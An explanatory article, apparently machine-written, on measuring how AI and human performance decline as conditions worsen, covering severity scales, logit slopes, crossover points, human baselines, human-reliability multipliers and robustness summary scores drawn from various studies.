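# Comparing how fast AI and human performance declines as conditions worsen

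## What does a peak score leave out?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for testing AI systems. It usually gives each system one number, such as the share of tasks the system gets right. Leaderboards rank systems by that number, and claims that a machine has matched or overtaken people compare it with a similar number for humans. The test conditions are usually good, with sharp pictures, complete instructions, working tools and no deliberate attempts to trick the test-taker. The *clean score* is performance in these standard, favourable conditions, and it appears on a leaderboard as a system's peak score.

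On an optician's chart, the letters shrink from line to line, and the result is the size at which the patient begins to misread them. The proposal is to test AI systems in a similar way by making conditions steadily worse, recording how steeply performance falls, doing the same with people, and finding the point where one drops below the other. Conditions can worsen in several ways. Pictures and sound can get noisier, and time can run short. Tasks can also get longer. For AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step work on their own), the *time horizon* measures the effect of this as the task length, in human working time, at which an agent succeeds with a stated probability. Problems can differ from the data developers used to build or test a system, which is called *distribution shift*. Someone may also write inputs that are meant to mislead.

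### A machine, a person and two curves

Such a test needs a scale of *severity*, meaning how far a condition has worsened, such as decibels of noise, hours of work, or numbered steps. Setting the steps takes care because an alteration may not have the intended severity. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, altered 100 school arithmetic problems at up to five levels and classified most of the altered versions by their measured level, so a text intended as level 3 but measured at level 2 counted as level 2. A *degradation curve* plots performance against severity for one system or one group of people.

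Percentages describe these curves badly. A fall from 98% to 96% doubles the errors, while a fall from 58% to 56% hardly changes them. Analysts therefore often convert a success rate p into its *logit*, the natural logarithm of the odds of success:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A success rate of 50% has a logit of 0. A rate of 98% means odds of 49 to 1 and a logit of 3.89. Many degradation curves are roughly S-shaped, level near the top, steep in the middle and level near the bottom. Converting success rates to logits can straighten such a curve into a line with a single *slope*, the change in performance per unit of severity.

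Suppose a machine scores 98% on some task at severity 0 and a person scores 93%. In logits, these scores are 3.89 and 2.59. With each step of severity, the machine loses 1.2 logits and the person loses 0.5.

| Severity | Machine, logit | Machine, success | Person, logit | Person, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.89 | 98% | 2.59 | 93% |
| 1 | 2.69 | 94% | 2.09 | 89% |
| 2 | 1.49 | 82% | 1.59 | 83% |
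| 3 | 0.29 | 57% | 1.09 | 75% |
| 4 | −0.91 | 29% | 0.59 | 64% |

The machine starts 1.30 logits ahead and loses 0.7 logits of that lead per step, so the curves meet at 1.30 / 0.7, or about 1.86 steps, where both performers succeed about 84% of the time. This is the *crossover point*, the severity at which the order of the two reverses. It is exact only because the numbers are invented; an estimate from real data has a margin of error. A *threshold* is the severity at which a single performer falls to a chosen level of performance. For a level of 50%, the machine's threshold is about 3.2 steps and the person's is about 5.2.

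From severity 0 to severity 1, the machine and the person each lose about four percentage points, although the machine's slope in logits is more than twice as steep. By severity 3, the machine trails by 18 points. An evaluator who tested only at severities 0 and 1 would find the machine ahead by nearly the same margin both times and could easily conclude that it would stay ahead.

The person's performance also declines as conditions worsen, so if the evaluator had drawn it as a flat line at 93%, the machine's curve would have crossed it far too early, at about 1.09 steps. A *human baseline* is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. Most benchmark papers that report one give a single figure, which amounts to a flat line, and hardly explain how they got it. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 101 papers that introduce benchmarks of questions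 about images. They found no human baseline in 52 of them, and only one paper that stated a time limit for its human participants.

They then measured how much such details matter, using 960 of these questions. Participants saw each picture either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and read the question either before the picture or only after it. People got 66.9% right when they had only a glimpse and read the question afterwards, and 81.0% when they read the question first and had unlimited time. On one of the ten benchmarks, the best and worst conditions were 24 points apart. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat the people who had only a glimpse, and 6 beat the people who had unlimited time and knew the question. The models' scores were the same in both comparisons, so the difference came entirely from the human scores. Two viewing times are too few to trace a curve, but they show that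 "human level" depends on the conditions under which people are tested.

Human performance doesn't have to fall from the start, either. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models a worker whose accuracy rises during a warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped curve as fatigue sets in. The worker is simulated using assumptions from cognitive psychology, so the curve is not a measurement of human decline. But if real people behave this way, a straight line in logits fits them poorly at low workloads.

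### Graceful and abrupt decline

Engineers have an older term, graceful degradation, for a system's ability to "tolerate failures by reducing functionality or performance, rather than shutting down completely". In *Designing Graceful Degradation into Complex Systems*, Edwards and Lee use this definition for air traffic control, where a total shutdown would leave nobody to keep airborne aircraft apart. If the radar fails in light traffic, a controller can fall back on older procedures and go on handling fewer aircraft, but in a crowded sector the controller may not have time to do so. Edwards and Lee describe an envelope with an optimum, a margin of tolerance around it, and a limit beyond which decline becomes likely, though they stress that they have not validated this concept.

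Several words describe the opposite of graceful degradation. ATIS's telecommunications glossary entry *degradation* gives "catastrophic" as the usual counterpart of "graceful". Woods (2018), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, uses "brittleness" for a rapid fall-off or collapse once events push a system beyond what it can handle. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, apply the distinction to AI agents. They argue that an evaluation should establish, among other things, which way an agent degrades, because certification in fields such as aviation already demands predictable behaviour under stress.

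On a degradation curve, graceful decline appears as a gentle, unbroken slope, and abrupt failure as a level stretch followed by a sharp drop. *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports a clear example of abrupt failure. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered questions about texts that filled more and more of its context, the amount of text it can take in at once. Its F1 score, a measure of answer quality between 0 and 1, stayed between 0.55 and 0.58 up to 40% of the maximum context length. Between 40% and 50% it dropped to about 0.3, and it did not recover at longer lengths. A single line fitted to the whole range would have a moderate slope that matches no part of the curve, and tests at only 10, 20 and 30% would not have revealed the coming drop.

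A model's rate of decline also depends on what gets worse, so no single rate can be reported beside its clean score. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) reports the rate for four video models as percentage points lost per level of severity, separately for each kind of damage to the picture. Three of the models declined fastest under elastic distortion, which warps the image like a stretched rubber sheet. The fourth, VideoPrism, declined fastest under changes in brightness.

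People's performance, like that of machines, may decline abruptly rather than gradually. The 12 retired air traffic controllers whom Edwards and Lee interviewed described leaving larger safety buffers when tired, and looking for more time and airspace when a storm closes part of the sky. These adjustments can keep the performance curve level while the strain on controllers grows, but once there is nothing left to adjust, performance may drop steeply. Woods describes this kind of exhaustion in organisations, whose capacity to respond can run out as disturbances pile up.

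### The proposal as four claims

The case for measuring curves comes down to four statements, which need different kinds of evidence:

1. Real conditions are often worse than test conditions.
2. Performers with similar clean scores decline at different rates.
3. Their order can therefore reverse as conditions worsen.
4. Knowing where it reverses helps to foresee failures.

There is good evidence from programming that test conditions are easier than real ones. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 requests that developers had typed to coding agents with the problems in two standard benchmarks. It found that 88% of the real requests stated the problem and little or nothing else, compared with 7% of the benchmark problems. When the researchers cut benchmark problems down to match, seven models solved 6.4 percentage points fewer of them on average. The direction of the gap is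 hard to dispute, but the 88% probably overstates how often agents have so little information to work with, because the comparison used only the first message of each session and a real user can answer questions later.

*OWE-Bench* (2026) studies the same gap with long engineering tasks, in which agents develop a solution on example cases and are then tested on hidden ones. The agents predicted that they would score 5.5 points higher on the examples than on the hidden cases, which was about a third of the actual difference. The difference was small on most of the tasks whose examples were drawn in the same way as the hidden cases, and larger where the hidden cases tested something the examples had not. Conditions are therefore often, but not always, worse in use than in testing, and a clean score can be quite accurate when the two are similar.

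The evidence is split on whether models with equal peak scores decline at different rates. Rates of decline differ widely under some kinds of worse conditions and little under others. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) gave ten models office and software tasks, then repeated each task with one source of information incomplete, cluttered or wrong. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 with clean information on APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work in banking, consulting and law. With disturbed information, Hunyuan-3-High fell to 54.1 and Qwen3.8-Max to 36.4. Their *relative loss*, the share of the clean score that disappears under worse conditions, was 15.5% and 43.1% respectively. But among the seven coding models of Kim and colleagues, relative losses ranged only from 10.3% to 16.2%. Most of the 15 models that Rabanser and colleagues studied handled failing tools and altered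 data formats about equally well, but they differed considerably in how they handled reworded instructions.

A leader that declines faster than a rival will fall behind it if conditions get bad enough, but it is an open question whether this happens under the conditions users meet. The most striking case in *AgentPerturb* is DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which led the ten models on clean APEX-Agents tasks with 88.0 and fell to 47.0, while GPT-5.6-Sol went from 85.5 to 80.6. The clean lead deserves little weight because it comes from one run on each of 25 tasks and amounts to less than one task. The later gap of more than 33 points deserves more. On Toolathlon, the study's second benchmark, no model fell below one that had started behind it. Kim and colleagues report that MiMo V2.5 Pro climbed from fourth place to second, but it passed Qwen3.7 Plus by half a point, which is within the variation between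 repeated runs.

Neither study can show where the curves cross, because each has only two points per model, one under clean conditions and one under worse conditions. Neither tested people. A slow decline doesn't by itself make a model good. Kimi-K3 had the smallest relative loss on APEX-Agents, 2.5%, but it started with a score of 40.0 and ended below seven of the other nine models.

Whether a crossover helps foresee failures is the hardest of these questions to settle, because it requires records of what went wrong in use, not more test scores. *OWE-Bench* offers some indirect support. Across the 21 tasks where the comparison was possible, the more the scores on example cases overstated the results on hidden ones, the less those scores helped in picking out the best attempt (a rank correlation of −0.81). This shows that clean scores can mislead when conditions change, but not that a crossover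 point would have done better. Woods gives a reason for doubt: the boundary of what a system can handle is uncertain and keeps moving, and the people responsible for the system are easily overconfident about where it lies. A crossover measured last year, for one kind of noise, may be in the wrong place today. How much a crossover matters in practice also depends on *exposure*, the share of real cases that occur at each level of severity. If nearly all cases fall short of 1.86 steps, the machine in the example remains the more accurate choice overall, even though it does much worse than the person at step 3.

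## How can people and machines be put on one scale of difficulty?

The size of a slope depends on the unit of severity, and software that damages test pictures uses a different unit for each kind of damage. In modelvshuman, a public set of pictures with human answers, the blur setting runs from 1 to 40 and the noise setting from 0 to 0.9, while contrast falls from 100% to 1% as the pictures get harder. At a blur setting of 10, a number far beyond the top of the noise scale, people still recognise more pictures than they would by guessing.

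A poor scale does more harm to some conclusions than to others. Suppose someone renumbers the severities in the invented example of the machine and the person from 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 to 0, 1, 4, 9, 16. The scores stay the same, but the machine's loss per unit, which was a constant 1.2 logits, now shrinks from 1.2 to 0.17, so its straight line becomes a curve that flattens out. The crossover still falls between the same two sets of test items, because renumbering cannot change who did better on each set, and the machine still loses 2.4 times as much as the person at every step. A comparison of two performers under one kind of damage therefore remains valid when the numbering is poor, but claims that a decline is gentle or abrupt do not, and neither do comparisons between blur and noise.

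People may also be unable to see a change that affects a network. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) discusses adversarial perturbations, which are small alterations computed to make a network misclassify a picture. Such an alteration can change the network's label from "orange" to "power drill". Some are too small to change a single bit on an ordinary 8-bit display, so a person looking at the screen sees the original picture.

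### A scale built from human accuracy

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, replace the software's settings with a measure of how much each setting hurts people. They took 14 kinds of distortion from modelvshuman, whose participants sorted pictures into 16 categories. Each distortion at each setting counts as one condition, which gives 65 conditions with four participants in each. For reference they used 28 accuracy scores on undistorted pictures. These scores bunch up near the top of the scale, so the researchers converted all accuracies to logits and then calculated, for each condition:

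Δ = (mean logit on distorted pictures − mean logit on undistorted pictures) / standard deviation of the logits on undistorted pictures

This is Glass's delta, an effect size that divides the difference in means by the standard deviation of the reference condition alone. If the formula also used the spread of scores on distorted pictures, a distortion that produced widely varying scores among people would look milder than it is.

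On undistorted pictures, the mean logit was 2.14, or just under 90% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.28. If all four participants in a condition scored 75%, a logit of 1.10, its Δ would be (1.10 − 2.14) / 0.28, or −3.7. At 50% correct, Δ would be −7.6, and at the guessing rate of one in 16, it would be about −17. Because the unit is the spread among people on undistorted pictures, a more varied group of participants would make every distortion look milder. With only four people per condition, each Δ has a standard error of at least about half a unit, assuming that people differ as much on distorted pictures as on undistorted ones.

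Very different settings can be similarly difficult on this scale. For people, a blur setting of 5 is about as hard as a setting of 1 on the high-pass filter, which keeps fine detail and removes broad shapes. In 7 of the 65 conditions, including rotation by 90 degrees and line sketches, human accuracy did not differ significantly from the reference, although a small difference could easily be missed with only four people per condition. Accuracy did differ significantly in the noise condition labelled 0.00, so a software setting of zero does not necessarily mean no added difficulty.

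Xu and colleagues then fitted a mixture of bell curves to the scores and found that four groups, which they call reference, near, far and extreme, described them best. The extreme group consists of the 11 conditions in which people did no better than chance. The far group is the least distinct, probably because the data set has few conditions in that range. Some evidence suggests that the scale captures more than accuracy. People's patterns of mistakes were more similar between conditions in the same group (effect size 0.60) than between conditions with the same kind of distortion (0.16).

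The groups matter when judging which machines make mistakes like ours. Xu and colleagues tested 31 models from three families: convolutional networks, which build up a picture from small patches; vision transformers, which relate all parts of a picture to each other; and vision-language models, which also learn from text. They measured whether a model and a person failed on the same pictures and whether the two chose the same wrong answer. For both measures, they subtracted the agreement expected by chance. They then divided the average by the agreement between one person and another.

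In the near group, vision-language models and convolutional networks matched people more closely than vision transformers did. In the far group, vision-language models and transformers matched people most closely, and the convolutional networks' agreement with people fell almost to zero under blur and noise. A single ranking over all severities would have hidden this change. The models are old, such as VGG, ResNet and CLIP. The families also differ in training data as well as design, so the result does not show that design is the cause. Accuracy rankings changed less consistently. Most models were more accurate than people in the reference group. People often overtook them under heavy blur, but under high-pass filtering and low contrast the order mostly stayed the same from the near group to the far group.

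A scale built on human difficulty has a price, because it fixes the human curve in advance. Rearranging the formula gives

mean human logit = 2.14 + 0.28 × Δ

for every distortion. On this axis people always decline along the same straight line, so nobody can use it to find out whether human performance falls gently or collapses. The crossover is still a real finding, since it depends on where the machine's curve meets that line. But any error in measuring the people now sits in the axis, where it shifts the machines' points sideways.

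The scale also can't separate conditions at either end. Blur at 40 and high-pass filtering at 0.4 both reduce people to guessing, so the scale gives them roughly the same severity even if a machine could still recognize pictures altered by one of them. An alteration too small for people to see has a severity of zero, so the curve of a network that fails on it would drop vertically at the left edge of the graph. Some earlier researchers based the scale on a reference model's errors, which fixes that model's curve instead of the human one. A study of visually continuous corruption grades pictures by a computed measure of visible quality. This fixes neither curve in advance, but researchers must then show that the measure tracks difficulty.

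### Checking that harder settings are harder

On any scale, raising the level should make the task steadily harder. Golsefid's altered arithmetic problems showed that the intended difficulty can differ from the measured difficulty. Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues (2026), in *INCONVENIENT*, tested three such scales and found that one of them didn't work.

Their benchmark covers predictions from tables of data, such as medical records, when the training sample misrepresents the population. The researchers fit a simple linear model to half of each data set to measure how strongly each column predicts the outcome. They then pick training examples that exaggerate, weaken or reverse one of these relationships, and test the resulting models on the untouched other half. They can increase the severity by starting the selection from a smaller share of the data, distorting a more informative column,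 or changing the relationship by a larger factor.

The researchers considered a dial good if it changed the damage steadily in one direction and covered a wide range. They tested the dials on the 27 data sets that allowed every setting, so that all settings were compared on the same data. The first two dials met the standard. Distorting one of the most informative columns lowered R², the share of variation that a model explains, by 0.18 to 0.29, while distorting one of the least informative lowered it by less than 0.07. The third dial, the size of the change, was unreliable. Stronger exaggeration had no consistent effect in tasks that sort cases into categories, and weakening a relationship further did not reliably do more damage in tasks that predict a quantity.

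Rezaeimanesh and colleagues suspect side effects, because choosing examples to change one relationship also changes the others. In the sorting tasks, the other relationships typically changed by about as much as their original size. The strength of exaggeration did not measure difficulty, so a plot of performance against it would not have shown how performance changes as the task gets harder.

The benchmark had no human participants, so the difficulty settings that worked have been shown to run from easier to harder only for machines. Comparing machines with people requires a setting that makes the task steadily harder for both. A scale based on human performance guarantees this for the people whose results were used to build it, but it still has to be checked for machines.

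### Which people, tested how?

The human baseline is often the weaker half of the comparison. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, found prominent claims of superhuman performance that rested on baselines with no stated number of participants or recruitment method. One image classification study had used a single human annotator.

Reporting rules have become stricter since then. *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading benchmarks, gives full marks only to benchmarks that report human performance and how it was obtained. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, calls for the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and how long they had. It also calls for any important differences between the human and machine tests or, if there is no human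 baseline, an explanation. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes giving people and machines the same instructions, answer format and tools.

That proposal also defines the human sample as a demographically representative group of adults with at least an upper secondary education. This sample suits claims about general ability but would be a poor baseline for reading X-rays, where the alternative to the machine is a radiologist. Cowley and colleagues base the choice between novices and experts on the research question, and they exclude members of the research team. The choice can change the slope of a degradation curve as well as its starting point. Practice may help little with clear images but a great deal with degraded ones, so evaluators should report what training participants had with degraded material.

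Cowley and colleagues recommend running a pilot to check that participants understand the task and are paid fairly, and including easy trials to reveal who has stopped paying attention. Poor effort would do most harm at high severity, where giving up looks the same as being unable to do the task. Weak incentives already make the human data on long tasks harder to interpret. The hardest trials form the high-severity end of a degradation curve, so they need to be kept, although Cowley and colleagues suggest screening out trials that are too difficult or frustrating because participants may lose interest. Mixing these trials with easier ones in random order, and rewarding correct answers, seems a better solution.

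How many people are needed depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Alvarez and Konkle, in *Decision-margin consistency*, showed 45 people the same 160 edge-filtered pictures twice. Whether a person answered correctly the first time correlated at only 0.55 with whether they did the second time, so up to 69% of the variation in single answers was noise. Group averages were far steadier, correlating at 0.94 between rounds. Their simulations suggest that 20 to 40 participants are enough to rank pictures by difficulty. Measuring one person's accuracy on one picture to within five percentage points would take about 300 repetitions.

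Having only four participants per condition, as in modelvshuman, is therefore less of a problem than it sounds when only the average over many pictures matters, but it affects comparisons of individual mistakes more. Noise lowers the agreement between two people more than the agreement between a person and a machine that always gives the same answer, because both people's answers are noisy. Xu and colleagues divide human-machine agreement by human-human agreement, which probably makes the models look more human than they are. When Alvarez and Konkle allowed for noise in existing data, agreement between people rose dramatically, while agreement between people and machines rose only modestly.

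Even a well-run test measures what people did, which may be less than what they could do. Firestone describes this as the difference between performance and competence, a distinction he borrows from linguistics. A native speaker may lose track of a long sentence because they run out of working memory, even though they know the grammar. To separate performance from competence, Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or adapting the task to each. In one study he cites, researchers altered pictures to fool networks that processed them through a simulated retina. The alterations also made people mistake a cat for a dog at a brief glance.

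How abruptly accuracy seems to decline can depend on whether the test items were chosen by testing people or machines. In one study, researchers showed people and convolutional networks smaller and smaller patches of a picture. Human accuracy held up until the patches reached a critical size and then dropped sharply, while the networks' accuracy declined gradually. This looked like a fundamental difference, but the patches had been chosen through experiments on people. When other researchers chose patches by testing networks instead, the networks' accuracy also dropped sharply.

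Some differences survived such adjustments. Nine convolutional networks did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial, and Firestone could find no unfair constraint to explain the gap. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of an opposite bias, "anthropofabulation", which means judging machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. Comparing machines with measured human curves is a good way to avoid this bias.

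Whether a comparison should remove the handicaps on both sides depends on its purpose. Removing them makes sense when testing whether a network's vision works like human vision. But if the goal is to find out whether a night-shift inspector or a camera will miss more cracks, the handicaps should stay, because the inspector will have the same tired eyes and poor monitor at work.

### How safety engineers tabulate human decline

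Safety engineers have built tables that estimate how much worse people perform at work under poor conditions. The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which Williams proposed in 1985, starts with nine general types of task, each with a basic probability of error. It also lists 38 conditions that make errors more likely, each with a multiplier for its full effect. *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016) revised six of the multipliers and added two conditions.

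| Condition | Multiplier before the review | Multiplier after it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliarity with the task | 17 | 17 |
| Time pressure | 11 | 11 |
| Distraction or interruption | none | up to 4 |
| Inconsistent displays and procedures | 1.2 | 3 |
| Time of day, best to worst | none | 2.4 |
| High emotional stress | 1.3 | 2 |
| Disrupted sleep | 1.1 | 1.2 for each 24 hours of lost sleep |

HEART lists its conditions from the largest multiplier to the smallest. A poor signal, one that is hard to pick out from the surrounding noise, comes third, directly after time pressure, so its multiplier can be no higher than 11. When errors are rare, multiplying their rate by 17, the figure for unfamiliarity, lowers the logit of success by about 2.8. Multiplying it by 11, the figure for time pressure, lowers the logit by about 2.4. On these figures, time pressure would lower a reliable worker's logit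 about as much as two steps of severity lower the machine's in the invented example, and unfamiliarity would lower it somewhat more.

Conditions seldom apply in full, so an analyst gives each one a share between 0 and 1. Baweja, Coles and colleagues (2023), in *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors*, a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), set out the calculation:

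error probability = basic probability × [(multiplier − 1) × share + 1] × the same term for every other condition

The meaning of the share is unclear. Bell and Williams describe it as the proportion of the condition that applies. This makes it a measure of severity, and the formula then assumes that errors rise in a straight line as conditions worsen. Baweja and colleagues describe it as essentially the chance that the condition is present, which is closer to exposure, and the formula then gives an average over good and bad occasions. Either way, HEART has figures for the best and worst cases but no measured curve between them.

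Combining conditions is harder, because the same evidence about each condition alone can lead to very different forecasts for the two together. For a task with a basic error rate of 1%, a worker who has never done it before, and time pressure with a share of one half, the two multipliers are 17 and 6. Multiplying the basic rate by both gives an error probability of 102%. Adding the two increases instead, as a newer NRC method does for 17 of its 20 factors, gives 1 + 16 + 5 = 22 times the basic rate, or 22%. Multiplying the odds of error by both, which is the same as adding losses in logits, gives 51%.

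Baweja and colleagues asked eight specialists, most of them developers of such methods, how they had chosen their formulas. They had no strong views and mostly attributed the use of multiplication to historical convention. Experiments on combined stresses, such as heat and noise, tend to support adding the effects rather than multiplying them, though the results are mixed and most studies cover only one or two factors. The NRC has also compiled tables of human error data for individual conditions, and a separate table for combined effects.

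The multipliers have moderate support. Bell and Williams went through about 25,000 papers and abstracts and found 180 that met their criteria, which included at least ten participants per condition and usable counts of errors. They kept 32 of the 38 original conditions, including unfamiliarity and time pressure, either because new evidence supported the figure or because nothing new contradicted it. They don't say how many they kept for each reason, and a lack of contradicting evidence is weak support. The multipliers are also worst-case estimates that rest partly on expert judgement, and Williams was reviewing his own method. Bell and Williams are confident that the conditions matter and about their rough order, but they say the size of the effects is uncertain. That uncertainty matters for a crossover point because an error in the human slope moves it.

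## Which number should sum up the decline?

Even with a sound scale of severity, two analysts can look at the same scores and disagree about whose performance declined less. Suppose P's score falls from 90% to 80% when conditions worsen by one step, and Q's falls from 50% to 42%.

| Measure | P | Q | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in percentage points | 10 | 8 | Q |
| Relative loss | 11% | 16% | P |
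| Error rate in worse conditions divided by clean error rate | 2.0 | 1.16 | Q |
| Drop in logits | 0.81 | 0.32 | Q |
| Area under the curve, as an average score | 85% | 46% | P |
| Threshold at 50% success | 2.7 steps | 0 steps | P |
| Threshold at 80% of the clean score | 1.5 steps | 1.3 steps | P |

The thresholds assume that both performers go on losing the same number of logits at every step.

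Percentage points suit someone who pays for each failure, because they show that the worse conditions add ten failures per 100 cases for P and eight for Q. A team that repairs the failures will care about the ratio of error rates, because its work on P's output doubles. Relative loss suits a manager who has planned around each performer's usual output and wants to know what share of it will be lost.

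Logits suit the question of how strongly the conditions affect a performer, whatever level it started from. P's drop of 0.81 means that its odds of failure grew 2.25 times, because its errors doubled and its successes shrank by a factor of 1.125 (2 × 1.125 = 2.25). Relative loss uses only the successes and the error ratio uses only the failures, so the two measures can rank two performers in opposite orders.

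The area under the curve gives the average score over all severities. Weighting each severity by how often it occurs in use turns that average into the expected success rate. A threshold shows how far conditions can worsen before performance falls below what the job requires. Area and fixed-threshold results both improve with a higher starting score as well as a slower decline, so P does much better on both.

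It isn't always clear which measure a published figure uses. According to the survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers sometimes calculate "accuracy drop" as an absolute difference and sometimes as a percentage of the starting score. A 20% drop from a score of 80% could therefore leave 60% or 64%.

The choice of measure does not affect whether two performers cross between two tested severities. If P had started above Q and finished below it, P would have declined more on all of the first four measures. Those measures can disagree only about pairs whose order stays the same. The choice does matter when extrapolating beyond the tested range. P and Q would meet after 4.5 steps, at a success rate of about 19%, if their declines were extended as straight lines in logits. With straight lines in percentage points, they would never cross, because Q would reach zero first.

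*Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) uses the change in a model's rank between clean and noisy pictures, which equals the number of models that overtook it minus the number it overtook. This avoids choosing a scale of performance, but the result depends on which other models are tested. The model ranked first on clean pictures cannot gain a place, and a model with many others close to it in performance changes rank more easily than one with none.

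### Performers with little to lose

A coin flipped to answer yes-or-no questions scores about 50% at every severity. Its score doesn't fall in percentage points or logits, and its error ratio stays at 1, so it would count as perfectly robust under any measure of decline used alone.

Weak performers that do better than guessing benefit from a milder version of the same effect. If P and Q's test had four answer options, guessing would give 25%. P's margin over guessing would fall from 65 points to 55, a loss of 15%, and Q's from 25 to 17, a loss of 32%. Measured this way, Q's eight-point drop looks much more serious. *RSPDBench* (2026), a test of models that read satellite and aerial images, reports that once loss of spatial detail has ruined a model's performance, scores have little room left to fall, so further defects in the image can do little more damage.

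Dividing by the clean score fully removes the effect of the starting level only if worse conditions reduce every score by the same proportion, and there is no general reason to expect that. *Robust Onion* (2026), a study of systems that find objects in pictures, describes relative robustness (one minus relative loss) as independent of absolute performance, but finds a linear relationship between the two.

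Some robustness measures penalize models for low clean accuracy. *CHAOS* (2025), a chart-reading benchmark, combines relative and absolute loss so that, when two models drop by the same number of points, the one with lower clean accuracy gets the lower robustness score. Measuring the drop in logits often reverses this ranking. A fall from 90% to 80% is 0.81 logits, while a fall from 50% to 40% is only 0.41, so the weaker model looks more robust.

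Logits and error ratios fail when a model starts with a perfect score, because the logit of 100% is infinite and the error ratio requires dividing by zero. *Safety-Oriented Benchmarking of Large Language Models* tested how models would manage abnormal cervical screening results. On simple cases, GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3 Flash made no unsafe major errors. On complex ones, GPT-5.3 avoided such errors in 94.2% of its answers and Gemini 3 Flash in 76.8%. Percentage points still show a clear difference, with a drop of 5.8 points for GPT-5.3 and 23.2 for Gemini 3 Flash.

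The measures often agree. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026), a study of reworded questions, found similar trends with every robustness measure it examined. One of these was the standard deviation of a model's scores across versions of a question, which is zero for a model that gets every version wrong. But measures that show the same trend across many models can still rank two particular models differently, which matters to buyers because they usually compare only a few models at a time.

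### Corruption error

The best-known attempt at a standard score comes from image recognition. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 kinds of damage to pictures at five severities each. Some kinds are harder than others, so they divided each model's errors by those of AlexNet, an early neural network:

corruption error = sum of the model's error rates at the five severities / the same sum for AlexNet

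relative corruption error = sum of the model's increases over its clean error rate / the same sum for AlexNet

Hendrycks and Dietterich averaged both scores over the 15 kinds of damage and expressed them as percentages, so AlexNet gets 100 on each. ResNet-50, a later network, got 76.7 on the first because it made far fewer errors on damaged pictures, but 105.0 on the second because its error rate rose slightly more from its clean level. They concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet.

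That conclusion depends on the measure. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) lists AlexNet's error rates for each kind of damage, which makes it possible to work out ResNet-50's. On average, AlexNet's accuracy fell from 56.5% to about 21%, and ResNet-50's from 76.1% to about 39%. The two networks declined by similar amounts in percentage points (35 and 37) and in logits (1.58 and 1.61). But ResNet-50 did clearly better as a share of clean accuracy, losing 49% compared with AlexNet's 63%. It did clearly worse on the error ratio, which was 2.6 compared with 1.8 for AlexNet.

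The choice of reference network also affects how much each kind of damage counts. Changes in brightness raised AlexNet's error rate by 13 points, while impulse noise, which scatters wrong pixels over the picture, raised it by 49. In the relative score, a point lost to brightness therefore counts nearly four times as much as a point lost to impulse noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich called supposedly superhuman classifiers "decidedly subhuman", but neither score includes any measurement of people.

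In their results, DenseNet-121 made more errors than ResNet-50 on clean pictures (25.6% against 23.9%) but had a lower corruption error (73.4 against 76.7) and a lower relative corruption error.

### Collapse points and stability

Golsefid, who used altered arithmetic problems to show why severity needs measuring, proposes two more summary numbers. The collapse point is the lowest severity level at which a model's accuracy falls below 80% of its score on the unaltered problems. Stability is the share of correct answers, with each test weighted by how much of the problem's text was changed.

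The study tested four models on 4,473 altered problems. Six kinds of alteration left the right answer unchanged: rewording, typing errors, odd formatting, irrelevant sentences, padding and conflicting instructions. A seventh made the problem unanswerable, so the right response was to refuse or point out the flaw. The table compares clean accuracy with accuracy at level 5, the most severe.

| Model | Accuracy | Points lost | Relative loss | Error ratio | Logits lost |
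|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98% to 65% | 33 | 34% | 17.5 | 3.27 |
| gemini-2.5-flash | 94% to 46% | 48 | 51% | 9.0 | 2.91 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 89% to 41% | 48 | 54% | 5.4 | 2.45 |
| phi4-mini | 72% to 41% | 31 | 43% | 2.1 | 1.31 |

Ranking the models by robustness, whether in logits or by error ratio, exactly reverses their ranking by clean score. The weakest model, phi4-mini, also loses the fewest points. But o4-mini is the most accurate at both ends of the table, so choosing phi4-mini for its smaller decline would mean more wrong answers in every condition. Error ratios are also sensitive to small differences in clean scores near 100%. If o4-mini had started at 97% instead of 98%, its ratio would have been 11.7 instead of 17.5.

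Most of the fall comes at the last level, Level 5, and largely from problems with an impossible premise. The three stronger models flagged only 7% to 8% of these and calculated an answer to the rest. The smaller phi4-mini flagged 47%, which helps explain its shallow curve. An average over different kinds of stress can therefore show a steep drop that only one kind causes.

The collapse points avoid this by treating each kind separately. Gemini-2.5-flash and gpt-4o-mini have fairly similar clean scores, 94% and 89%, but gpt-4o-mini collapsed at level 1 when the problem contained irrelevant sentences and at level 3 when it contained padding, while gemini-2.5-flash never collapsed under either. All four models collapsed under conflicting instructions, gpt-4o-mini at level 2, phi4-mini at level 4 and the other two at level 5. Neither the clean score nor the total drop provides this practical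 information.

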